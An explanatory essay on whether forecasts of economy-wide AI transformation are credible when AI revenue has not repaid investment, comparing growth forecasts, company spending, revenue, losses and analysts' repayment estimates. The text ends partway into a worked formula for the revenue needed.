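# Is economy-wide transformation by AI a credible forecast when AI revenue has not repaid the investment?

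## The forecast, and the argument against it from unpaid investment

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers and some companies that build AI expect it within a few decades. Critics point out that revenue from selling AI has not repaid what companies and investors have put into building AI systems, which run on specialised chips in large data centres. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, much of it on technical infrastructure, according to an essay in Observer on the investment boom. Some critics conclude that AI is worth much less than its builders claim, and others that the money will run out before the promised change arrives.

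Whether either conclusion follows depends partly on how large a change the forecaster has in mind, and people describe changes of very different sizes in much the same way.

### Three forecasts that share a name

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and he needed a term for the kind of AI whose risks it planned to make a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as great as the one that followed the invention of farming or the rise of industry. He added a more detailed test, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

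- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It could be the core of a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

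Karnofsky put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10% or more, while calling the question close to impossible to forecast.

Muehlhauser explained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that readers tended to take the term to mean something smaller than Karnofsky meant. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The rise that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any change that came with the Black Death, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. Electricity belongs to the second industrial revolution, so a forecast that AI will matter as much as electricity did falls well short of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. Muehlhauser also noted that the 20-year forecast was for the arrival of AI that would make a transition more or less inevitable, though the transition itself could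 come later.

Economists call technologies like electricity general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg 1992, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) gives them three properties: many industries use them, they keep improving, and their improvement makes research more productive in the industries that use them. Electric motors, for instance, saved energy but also let manufacturers redesign their factories. Semiconductors qualify too, so a technology can be general-purpose without bringing a second industrial revolution.

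The forecasts imply very different growth rates. Output per head in the leading economies has risen by about 2% a year since 1900, according to a 2021 Open Philanthropy report. That 2% includes the gains from electricity, motor vehicles, computers and every other invention of the period. An extra 1% a year from AI alone is therefore a round, and probably generous, figure for a gain on the scale of electrification.

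Output per head had barely grown for centuries before industrialisation raised its growth to about 2% a year, a rate that multiplies it by about seven over a century. Forecasters who expect AI to match industrialisation within a few decades are predicting the same rise in less time. Achieving it in 30 years would require growth of about 6.8% a year.

A third group of forecasters means something faster still. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) used "explosive growth" to mean that the world economy grows by 30% a year. It has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30%, it would double every two to three years. In the full study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he assessed whether this could happen by 2100. The two participants in Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?* added the condition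 that the growth last at least a decade.

| Forecast | Growth rate | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the scale of electrification | 1% a year on top of existing growth | output 10% higher than without AI | output 35% higher than without AI |
| Change on the scale of industrialisation, within 30 years | 6.8% a year, per head | 1.9 times the starting level | 7 times the starting level |
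| Explosive growth | 30% a year | 14 times the starting level | 2,600 times the starting level |

A decade of such growth is enough to meet the definition, so the forecast doesn't depend on the figure of 2,600. Even after ten years the gap is enormous, and serious people hold views at both ends of it. Potlogea and Ho (2025) noted in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over a decade. That is under a fifth of the ten-year gain in the table's top row. One of the *Asterisk* debaters put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI automates most of the tasks that people now do, while the other put it at 10% to 20%. A study that found AI adding half a percentage point a year to growth would be strong evidence against Acemoglu's estimate but would do little to settle the *Asterisk* dispute.

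AI companies make large forecasts as well. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. It wrote that AI would rapidly transform every sector of the world economy "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet", as Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. That sentence includes no growth rate or date. The prospectus also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, which Anthropic called probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Spread over five or six years, IDC's total is 3% or 4% of annual world output, which is about $118 trillion. That is a large sum, but far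 short of a second industrial revolution.

Anthropic was also raising capital. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. A seller's belief in its product may be sincere and even correct, but it adds little to the evidence.

### Spending, revenue and productivity

The objection from unpaid investment relies on two accounting terms, capital expenditure and depreciation. Capital expenditure is the money a company spends in a year on assets that last, such as data centres and chips. Accountants spread this amount over the years in which the company uses the assets, as a cost called depreciation, rather than subtracting it all from the first year's profit. A company that pays $10 billion for chips with a working life of five years would typically record a cost of $2 billion a year,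 although it paid the whole $10 billion at the start. A company can therefore report a profit while spending more cash than it takes in. Meta remains highly profitable, yet in the third quarter of 2026 its operations brought in $2.12 billion less cash than it spent on capital expenditure, according to figures in Observer.

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business, including depreciation, exceed its revenue. A net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts, and it can be far larger. Anthropic's net loss of $42 billion in 2025 included an accounting charge of roughly $34 billion on financing that could convert into shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). That charge does not measure the cost of training a model or answering a customer's question.

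Young companies often report a run rate instead of annual revenue. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year, so a company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion. If the company is growing quickly, its run rate will be well above what it earned over the past twelve months. The company also hasn't earned the $12 billion yet, and customers may leave before it does.

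Forecasts of economic transformation concern the output of whole economies. The usual measure of technology's contribution is total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when the same workers and machines produce more than before, but not when a country doubles its output by doubling both. The distinction matters for AI because building data centres raises economic output at once, even if they then stand idle. AI-related investment in buildings and equipment added an estimated 0.5 percentage points to US growth in 2025, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Observer cited.

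### Missing returns as evidence about AI

One version of the objection is that a technology valuable enough to transform the economy would already bring its sellers enough revenue to cover its cost. AI does not bring in that much, so it is probably not that valuable, and a forecast that it will transform the economy is probably wrong.

Company accounts can show that revenue falls short, but the strength of the argument depends on how often technologies that later transformed an economy were still losing money at the same stage, which the accounts cannot show. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance. She thinks the probability that AI companies would be losing money at this stage is 95% if the forecast is false and 80% if it is true. The losses should then lower her estimate from 20% to about 17%. If she replaces the 80% with 30%, the same losses should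 lower it to about 7%. People who agree about every figure in the accounts can therefore still disagree this much about how far the losses count against the forecast.

The premise is open to doubt on timing, to begin with. Companies pay for data centres before they can sell anything that runs in them, and fast growth makes the gap wider. Imagine a company that gets back twice what it spends on each model, in equal instalments over the following two years, and that triples its spending every year. If it spends $1 billion in the first year, by the fourth it is spending $27 billion and taking in $12 billion. Every model pays for itself twice over, and the company is short of cash every year. (A company whose newest models will never pay could have exactly the same record so far, so the pattern is no proof of health either.)

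Some economists expect general-purpose technologies to start slowly. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models each new technology of this kind as drawing investment into whatever must accompany it before it becomes useful. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall during that phase, and faster growth comes only afterwards. Such a lag helps defend the forecast, but the longer it lasts, the harder it is to believe in a transformation within a few decades, let alone the rapid one in Anthropic's prospectus.

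A technology can create great value while its sellers keep little of it. Competition between AI developers pushes prices down towards costs, so customers keep more of the value. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described a related problem in general-purpose technologies, where the makers of the technology and the firms that use it each benefit from the other's inventions without paying for the full benefit. Observer recalled that many companies failed during the dot-com boom after investing in internet infrastructure that turned out to be valuable. Low revenue is therefore compatible with either large or small benefits to users. If the value has gone to users, it should be visible in lower costs or higher output among the firms that have adopted AI.

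Present revenue comes from the products on sale today, while Karnofsky's definition describes systems that could do the work of scientists or most of the jobs in the economy. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, believes that AI developers have yet to build a product that meaningfully raises productivity for most office workers, apart from coding agents (programs that write and revise software). He gave that view in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). At the time, 56.1% of businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI tools. If he is right, current sales are a poor guide to what more capable systems would earn.

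They are not evidence that such systems are coming, either. A forecaster could answer any bad news by saying that later products will be different, so anyone who gives this reply needs independent grounds for expecting better products. People inside the industry may be poor judges of those grounds. In the same *Fortune* article, the economist Benjamin Moll suggested that they predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the technology business to the whole economy. He compared this to the mistake that industry insiders made during Germany's gas crisis of 2022.

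### Missing returns as a limit on progress

Another version of the objection is that development will stall for lack of money before anyone builds transformative AI, even if such AI would have been worth far more than it cost. According to this argument, better AI systems require continued heavy spending, and the investors, lenders and large technology companies that provide the money will stop if returns do not come soon enough. The argument also assumes that returns will come too late to prevent this.

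The timing question is whether funders will wait as long as the technology needs. Borrowing shortens the wait, because lenders must be paid on schedule whether or not the profits have arrived, and AI companies have been borrowing more. There were signs of strain in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reportedly cut the target for a new funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, amid a fall in technology shares, according to Observer. But funders were still investing in November, when Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that was to go to the company itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

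If most of the benefit of AI goes to users, low revenue is weak evidence that AI is worthless, but it gives critics a better reason to expect that investors will give up on something worthwhile. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg similarly concluded that makers and users of general-purpose technologies both innovate "too little, too late" when they deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions. Anyone who defends the forecast by attributing low revenue to users getting most of the benefit has to explain who will keep paying for the research. Some funders may profit elsewhere, for example by selling chips or cloud computing to AI developers, but those profits depend on the same flow of investment.

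A halt in funding would do less damage to a forecast if today's systems are already good enough to fulfil it. Firms could go on learning to use existing models even if spending on new ones fell, so a gain on the scale of electrification might survive a crash. Industrialisation-scale change and explosive growth both rely on systems that nobody has built yet, so a long interruption in funding would hurt those forecasts far more. It might still only delay them, because the technology can go on improving after share prices collapse.

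Critics also argue that progress could stall because the supply of text written by people is finite. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have improved partly by learning from ever more of this text. Once developers have used most of it, the critics say, further spending on larger models will bring less and less improvement.

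## What company accounts show about AI spending and revenue

Figures for AI spending and revenue vary in quality because the companies have different duties to publish them. The large cloud companies, or "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), report results every quarter. Anthropic had to disclose its accounts in the prospectus for its share sale. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from journalists who have seen its documents or spoken to unnamed people familiar with them.

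### Spending on data centres and chips

The four large cloud companies had capital expenditure of $410 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 alone, they spent $496.7 billion, 93% more than in the same months of 2025. Amazon spent $175.7 billion of this, Alphabet $132 billion, Microsoft about $106 billion and Meta $83.1 billion, according to a Turkish report on their results, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

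Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). Microsoft projects about $170 billion, according to The Tribune's *Microsoft revenue rises 19% to USD 92.3 billion as cloud growth accelerates* (2026). In July, Meta (2026) projected $130 billion to $145 billion. With Alphabet's $195 billion to $205 billion, the total is about $715 billion to $740 billion.

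| Period | Capital expenditure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $410 billion | spent, four companies |
| January to September 2026 | $497 billion | spent, four companies |
| All of 2026 | $715–740 billion | the four companies' plans, July to October 2026 |
| 2027 | up to $1,163 billion | Bank of America estimate for the hyperscalers |

The rows are only roughly comparable because tallies differ in how they treat leased equipment. The last row is an analyst's estimate reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The companies have been vaguer about 2027. Amazon expects a significant increase in spending, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, also told analysts to expect a significant increase and promised details later. *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026), from the Taiwanese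 news site 聯合新聞網, put Alphabet's 2027 spending above $300 billion, but its quotation from Ashkenazi does not include that figure.

Some of this money is unrelated to AI. Amazon's $220 billion, for example, includes spending on warehouses and vans, although most of it is for Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. The mix has also shifted towards equipment such as chips, which wears out or becomes outdated quickly and so has to earn back its price in far less time than a building does. Processors and other short-lived assets made up about 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 50% a year earlier.

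The four companies could pay for all this with cash from their ordinary business, but only just. Their operations brought in $498 billion in the first nine months of 2026, $1.3 billion more than their capital expenditure. A year earlier, the margin was $144.3 billion. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, differed widely among the companies. Amazon (2026) reported minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, compared with $14.8 billion for the previous twelve months. In the third quarter alone, Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion and Microsoft's was $18.6 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room*.

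### Revenue, and the rate at which it arrives

Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to investor documents that Fortune (2026) described. It rose to $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

We have to work out Anthropic's 2025 revenue from other numbers in the filing. The company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 1,200% more than in the same months of 2025, so its revenue in those months of 2025 was about $2.6 billion. Its headcount and revenue per employee imply roughly another $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

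OpenAI's revenue passed $1 billion in 2023 and was about $13 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*. Its quarterly revenue first reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That was almost 50% more than the second quarter's $6.7 billion, which was 18% more than the first quarter's revenue.

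Microsoft and Amazon have disclosed AI revenue only as annual run rates. Microsoft's AI products had reached $37 billion in April, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. In July, Amazon reported more than $25 billion each for its AI cloud services and its chip business. These two figures may overlap, since customers can rent Amazon's chips through its cloud.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
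|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4–5 billion | worked out from the filing |
| Anthropic | first quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | documents for investors |
| Anthropic | second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | filed |
| Anthropic | third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | filed |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $13 billion | press reports |
| OpenAI | first quarter 2026 | about $5.7 billion | worked out from reported growth |
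| OpenAI | second quarter 2026 | $6.7 billion | press reports |
| OpenAI | third quarter 2026 | about $10 billion | press reports |
| Microsoft, AI products | April 2026 | $37 billion a year | run rate |
| Amazon, AI cloud services | July 2026 | over $25 billion a year | run rate |
| Amazon, chips | July 2026 | over $25 billion a year | run rate |

A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so it can be much higher than a growing company's revenue for the past year. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported a figure more than three times Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to June, which was about $20 billion. The run rate was a good guide to third-quarter revenue, which was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. The $65 billion and $68 billion figures are so close that growth must have slowed considerably after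 midsummer, unless Anthropic's run rate includes something that its recorded revenue leaves out.

OpenAI ended September with a run rate of about $50 billion, but its revenue for the quarter was equivalent to $40 billion a year. It calculates the run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

That run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The September figure is well supported because Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave it in an interview. The November figure comes from unnamed people, who blamed much of the stall on a poor reception for the company's latest model, GPT-6.2.

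Two flat months are a short record, and the stall will be hard to see in quarterly revenue. At a steady $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. It could then report quarterly growth of 25% even if its monthly sales had not risen since September, and its revenue for 2026 would reach the $35 billion it expects. But OpenAI has told investors that revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027, which would require an average run rate over the year of more than double November's.

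### Sales through partners

In late September, press reports put OpenAI's revenue run rate near $70 billion. By 8 October the figure was about $50 billion, after a report in the Financial Times. The higher figure included partners' gross revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile blog post, so the drop does not mean OpenAI lost $20 billion of business. The $50 billion figure has firmer support, because Reuters reported it in October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI no cumple su meta de ingresos del cuarto trimestre* (2026).

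Gross and net revenue can differ when one company sells another's product. Suppose a business pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $30 and passes on $70. The developer's gross revenue from the sale is $100, and its net revenue is $70. Accounting rules allow either figure to be reported, depending on the developer's role in the sale, but comparing two companies is misleading if one reports gross revenue and the other reports net.

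Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the sales it makes through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic's lead of $17 billion to $10 billion in the third quarter is therefore partly due to this accounting difference. If the missing $20 billion was all partner sales, OpenAI's gross run rate in September was about the same as Anthropic's average run rate for the quarter.

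The accounting method doesn't change the size of a loss in dollars. A developer that counts the full $100 as revenue must also record the partner's $30 as a cost, which leaves the same $70 to cover everything else.

### The same dollar in two sets of accounts

AI developers spend much of their revenue on computing power, and the companies that supply it record those payments as their own revenue. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. They totaled about $18.8 billion in those nine months of 2026, or 57 cents for every dollar of Anthropic's revenue. If a bank paid Anthropic $100 million and Anthropic paid $57 million of it to a cloud company, the two companies would report a combined $157 million of revenue, although only $100 million came from a customer outside the industry.

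Microsoft's accounts also overlap with OpenAI's because Microsoft is reportedly entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, under an agreement the two companies amended in April. On OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, that share would be about $2 billion, which would count as both OpenAI's sales and Microsoft's income.

Only payments from outside the AI industry count towards whether AI as a whole is earning back its cost. This excludes what AI developers pay cloud companies, although that money is worth as much to a cloud company's shareholders as any other customer's, provided the developers can keep paying. OpenAI's costs are more than twice its revenue, so part of what it pays its suppliers comes from investors who have yet to see a return.

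Some of those investors are also suppliers. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, said in 2025 that it might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps of $10 billion, to help OpenAI buy Nvidia's products. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also its largest business counterparties, according to PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter that pieces together supplier finance from other companies' filings, describes a less direct arrangement in which a separate company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip company, has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt.

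A chip company that invests $10 billion in a customer and then sells it $10 billion of chips has exchanged its chips for shares. It gains only if the shares turn out to be worth what it paid, so the sale is weak evidence that anyone outside the industry wants what the chips produce. The sale is still real, since the chips exist and people use them, and suppliers in many industries lend to their customers.

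These stakes can also make AI look more profitable for a supplier than it is. Amazon's net income was $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about three times as much as in the third. Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) attributes most of a $53.4 billion pre-tax gain in the second quarter to its investments in Anthropic. That part of the gain came from an increase in the investments' value on paper, not from selling AI.

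### Losses, commitments and cash

The same rise in Anthropic's value produced a loss in Anthropic's own accounts. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $104 billion. As in 2025, most of it came from financing that can convert into shares, including loans called convertible notes. If a lender puts in $1 billion and the shares it could claim rise in value to $3 billion, the company records a loss of $2 billion, even though it has paid out no money. Existing shareholders will, however, own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert. Over the second and third quarters together, Anthropic's net loss was almost $90 billion, while its operations made a profit of about $0.4 billion.

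Operating results are a better guide. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to the high price of computing power bought at short notice. It also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced the quarter's revenue growth by about $600 million, which suggests that customers are already getting some of the benefit of competition.

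Reports of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss differ because they measure different things. The Wall Street Journal reported an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. The Financial Times put the loss at about $13.5 billion including share-based pay, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The second figure can be compared with Anthropic's $567 million loss, which also includes share-based pay. On that basis, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue, and Anthropic lost about three cents. OpenAI's loss for the quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

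OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. Cash burn is how much more money a company pays out than its business brings in. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough for almost three years at the 2026 rate. The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples, so a longer stall in sales would use up that reserve sooner unless the company cut its spending.

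Both companies have promised to spend far more than they now earn. Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. OpenAI has committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, or 15 times its annualized revenue. Little of this is an expense yet, because a company records the cost of computing power as it uses it. Suppliers, however, already count the commitments in their backlogs of contracted work. Amazon's cloud division reported a backlog of $578 billion, some of which comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it will collect that money only if its customers can pay.

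### How much of the investment has come back

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $56 billion in the first nine months of 2026, when the four large cloud companies spent almost nine times as much on capital expenditure. That comparison leaves out a good deal of AI revenue. Adding Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue to the run rates of OpenAI, Microsoft's AI products and Amazon's two AI businesses gives about $205 billion a year, less than 30% of what the four cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. This total counts some dollars twice, but it omits Google's AI sales and any extra advertising that Meta sells because AI has improved its targeting. The sellers also have to pay for electricity and staff out of this revenue.

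No plausible correction to these numbers would show that the industry as a whole has recovered its investment. PitchBook calculated earlier in 2026 that Anthropic, the financially healthier of the two developers, had used $126.8 billion of capital without generating any free cash flow over its lifetime. Much of the equipment is new and has years of use left, so the shortfall doesn't show that the spending was a mistake. The revenue needed to justify the spending depends on how long the equipment lasts and how much profit its owners require.

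The cloud companies' results are more encouraging. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew by 48% while Microsoft's capital expenditure grew by about 30%, and Microsoft says customers want more computing power than it can supply. But part of that demand comes from AI developers spending investors' money, and most of the cost of the equipment bought in 2026 will appear in the accounts as depreciation in later years.

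Revenue growth matters more than losses in judging the forecast of economic transformation. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, which would be hard to explain if AI had little value to paying customers. But OpenAI's growth stalled in the autumn, which shows how quickly such growth can stop at a single company. The two developers' combined revenue is also still small relative to the economy that AI is supposed to transform. At their autumn pace, they were taking in about $118 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of world output.

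## How much revenue would repay the investment

Analysts' estimates of the revenue AI must earn to repay its investors range from $200 billion to $3 trillion. Some are for revenue per year, and others are for revenue over the life of the equipment. If chips last five years, mistaking a lifetime figure for a yearly one makes the required annual revenue look five times as large as it is.

### Sequoia's two doublings

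The best-known estimate comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who has updated it every year since 2023. In *AI's $200B Question*, he began with the $50 billion a year he expected Nvidia to be earning from AI chips by the end of 2023. He doubled this to $100 billion because he reckoned a data centre spends about a dollar on energy for every dollar of chips. He doubled it again so that the businesses using the chips could keep half their revenue as margin. One year's chips would therefore have to bring in $200 billion over their working life, and more if the cloud companies renting them out were to make a profit.

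Cahn compared that total with a deliberately generous guess at annual AI revenue of about $71 billion: $1 billion for OpenAI, $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for six other companies. He concluded that at least $125 billion was missing. But he had subtracted one year's revenue from the amount needed over the chips' lifetime. At $71 billion a year, cumulative revenue would reach $200 billion in less than three years. The subtraction is valid only if companies keep buying the same quantity of chips every year, because each year's revenue must then repay several years' purchases at once.

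The same two doublings produced $600 billion in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024 and $840 billion a year later. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026), published in July, gives the latest figure, $1.5 trillion. Cahn got the same answer by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected the large cloud companies to spend on data centres in 2026. The four estimates add up to about $3 trillion, his figure for everything built since ChatGPT launched. That is also a lifetime total, and it is rough because he used run rates instead of actual sales.

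Cahn has kept the multiplier but changed the reasons for it. In 2023 the first doubling covered energy. In 2026 it covers all the capital expenditure on a data centre apart from chips, but not the electricity bill. Cost assumptions from the investment bank Goldman Sachs suggest that this doubling is about right, or if anything slightly low. One of Nvidia's Rubin chips costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3 kilowatts. At $15 million per megawatt for the data centre and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply, housing and powering the chip costs another $54,000 to $63,000, depending on how the power used for cooling is counted. The total is 1.7 to 1.8 times the cost of the chip. Goldman also assumes that Nvidia gets only 75% of all spending on computing equipment, so total investment is more like 2.2 to 2.4 times Nvidia's sales.

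His second doubling is a round number. Half of the $1.5 trillion repays the $750 billion, and the other half has to cover electricity, staff, research and every company's profit. The method gives the same answer whether the money arrives in two years or in ten.

### Bain's and JPMorgan's yearly figures

*How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consulting firm Bain, estimates that the world could need 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and that building the data centres would take about $500 billion a year. Bain's study of cloud companies suggested that they can sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of their revenue, so it multiplied the $500 billion by four to estimate that $2 trillion in annual revenue would be needed. This estimate assumes that AI will have roughly the same costs and asset lives as cloud computing has had.

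Bain then calculated that companies would supply $1.2 trillion of the $2 trillion if they moved all their in-house computing to the cloud and spent on data centres whatever AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and research. The remaining $800 billion is therefore what is left to find after a hypothetical shift in other companies' budgets, not a forecast of AI revenue. The Spokesman-Review's *Why fears of a trillion-dollar AI bubble are growing* nevertheless reported that Bain had predicted a shortfall of that size in AI companies' revenue. Bain added to the confusion with the headline of its press release, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), since some of the $2 trillion would come from existing IT budgets.

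JPMorgan's estimate is much lower. Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* (2025) quotes the bank's analysts as writing in November 2025 that a 10% return on the AI investment they had modelled through 2030 would require about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity". *AI Infrastructure Demands $650 Billion in Annual Revenue for Viable Returns* puts that investment at more than $5 trillion, with yearly funding needs rising from about $700 billion in 2026 to over $1.4 trillion in 2030. Fortune's *What bubble* (2026) reports that JPMorgan has since raised its total from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. If the required revenue rose in proportion, it would now be about $700 billion a year.

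JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion a year looks too low if it means total revenue. A 10% return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year, which leaves $140 billion for running the data centres and replacing worn-out chips. Even with no running costs, repaying the investment with that return would take about 16 years. Buildings may last that long, but chips are not expected to. JPMorgan may have meant a narrower kind of revenue. Bain requires three times as much revenue for about half as much investment, so the two figures cannot both be sound estimates of the same thing.

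| Estimate | Calculation | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, 2023 | $50 billion × 2 × 2 | $200 billion | life of one year's chips |
| Sequoia, 2024 | about $150 billion × 2 × 2 | $600 billion | life of one year's chips |
| Cahn, July 2026 | $750 billion × 2 | $1.5 trillion | life of one year's equipment |
| Cahn, running total | sum of four estimates | about $3 trillion | life of all equipment since ChatGPT |
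| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion × 4 | $2 trillion | every year by 2030 |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | 10% return on about $5.1 trillion | $650 billion | every year, without end |

### Mistakes in the retelling

Several writers have misreported these figures. StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Loses Top Exec Fidji Simo* (2026) carried an article that gave Cahn's $1.5 trillion as the amount spent on AI infrastructure in 2026, double the actual amount. *Infinite Demand vs. Capital Velocity* (interestingengineering, 2026) presented his earlier $600 billion as extra revenue the industry needs every year. Spread over five years, that sum is $120 billion a year.

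J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized?* misstates the bank's own $650 billion figure. It describes the figure as the revenue needed for a 10% return on "current AI investments", but the original estimate covered five years of spending, most of which had not happened yet. VCPost's *AI Investment Bubble Concerns Grow as Big Tech Spending Soars* repeated the error in 2026 and compared the $650 billion with actual AI revenue of about $25 billion a year, which makes the industry appear to earn one twenty-sixth of what it needs.

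The $25 billion figure is too low for 2026, though it would have been a reasonable rough count of developers' revenue in 2025. Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its filing as reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The half-year figure alone is a pace of more than $32 billion a year. With OpenAI's reported revenue included, the two developers were already taking in about $42 billion a year in the first quarter.

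Even the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, among the industry's harshest critics, uses a much higher number. Its *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0* (2026) put the whole industry's revenue for 2026 at barely $100 billion. Its *AI Is Too Expensive* (2026) estimates that breaking even would take at least $3 trillion of AI revenue. That figure is cumulative, like Cahn's, but it covers different spending, about $2.5 trillion by the large cloud companies, including their plans for 2027.

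### A worked example

The required revenue depends on four quantities: the amount invested (K), the yearly return that investors want (r), the number of years for which the assets earn money (n), and the share of revenue that remains after running costs (m). If the assets earn the same amount each year, the revenue needed per year is:

R = (K ÷ m) × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

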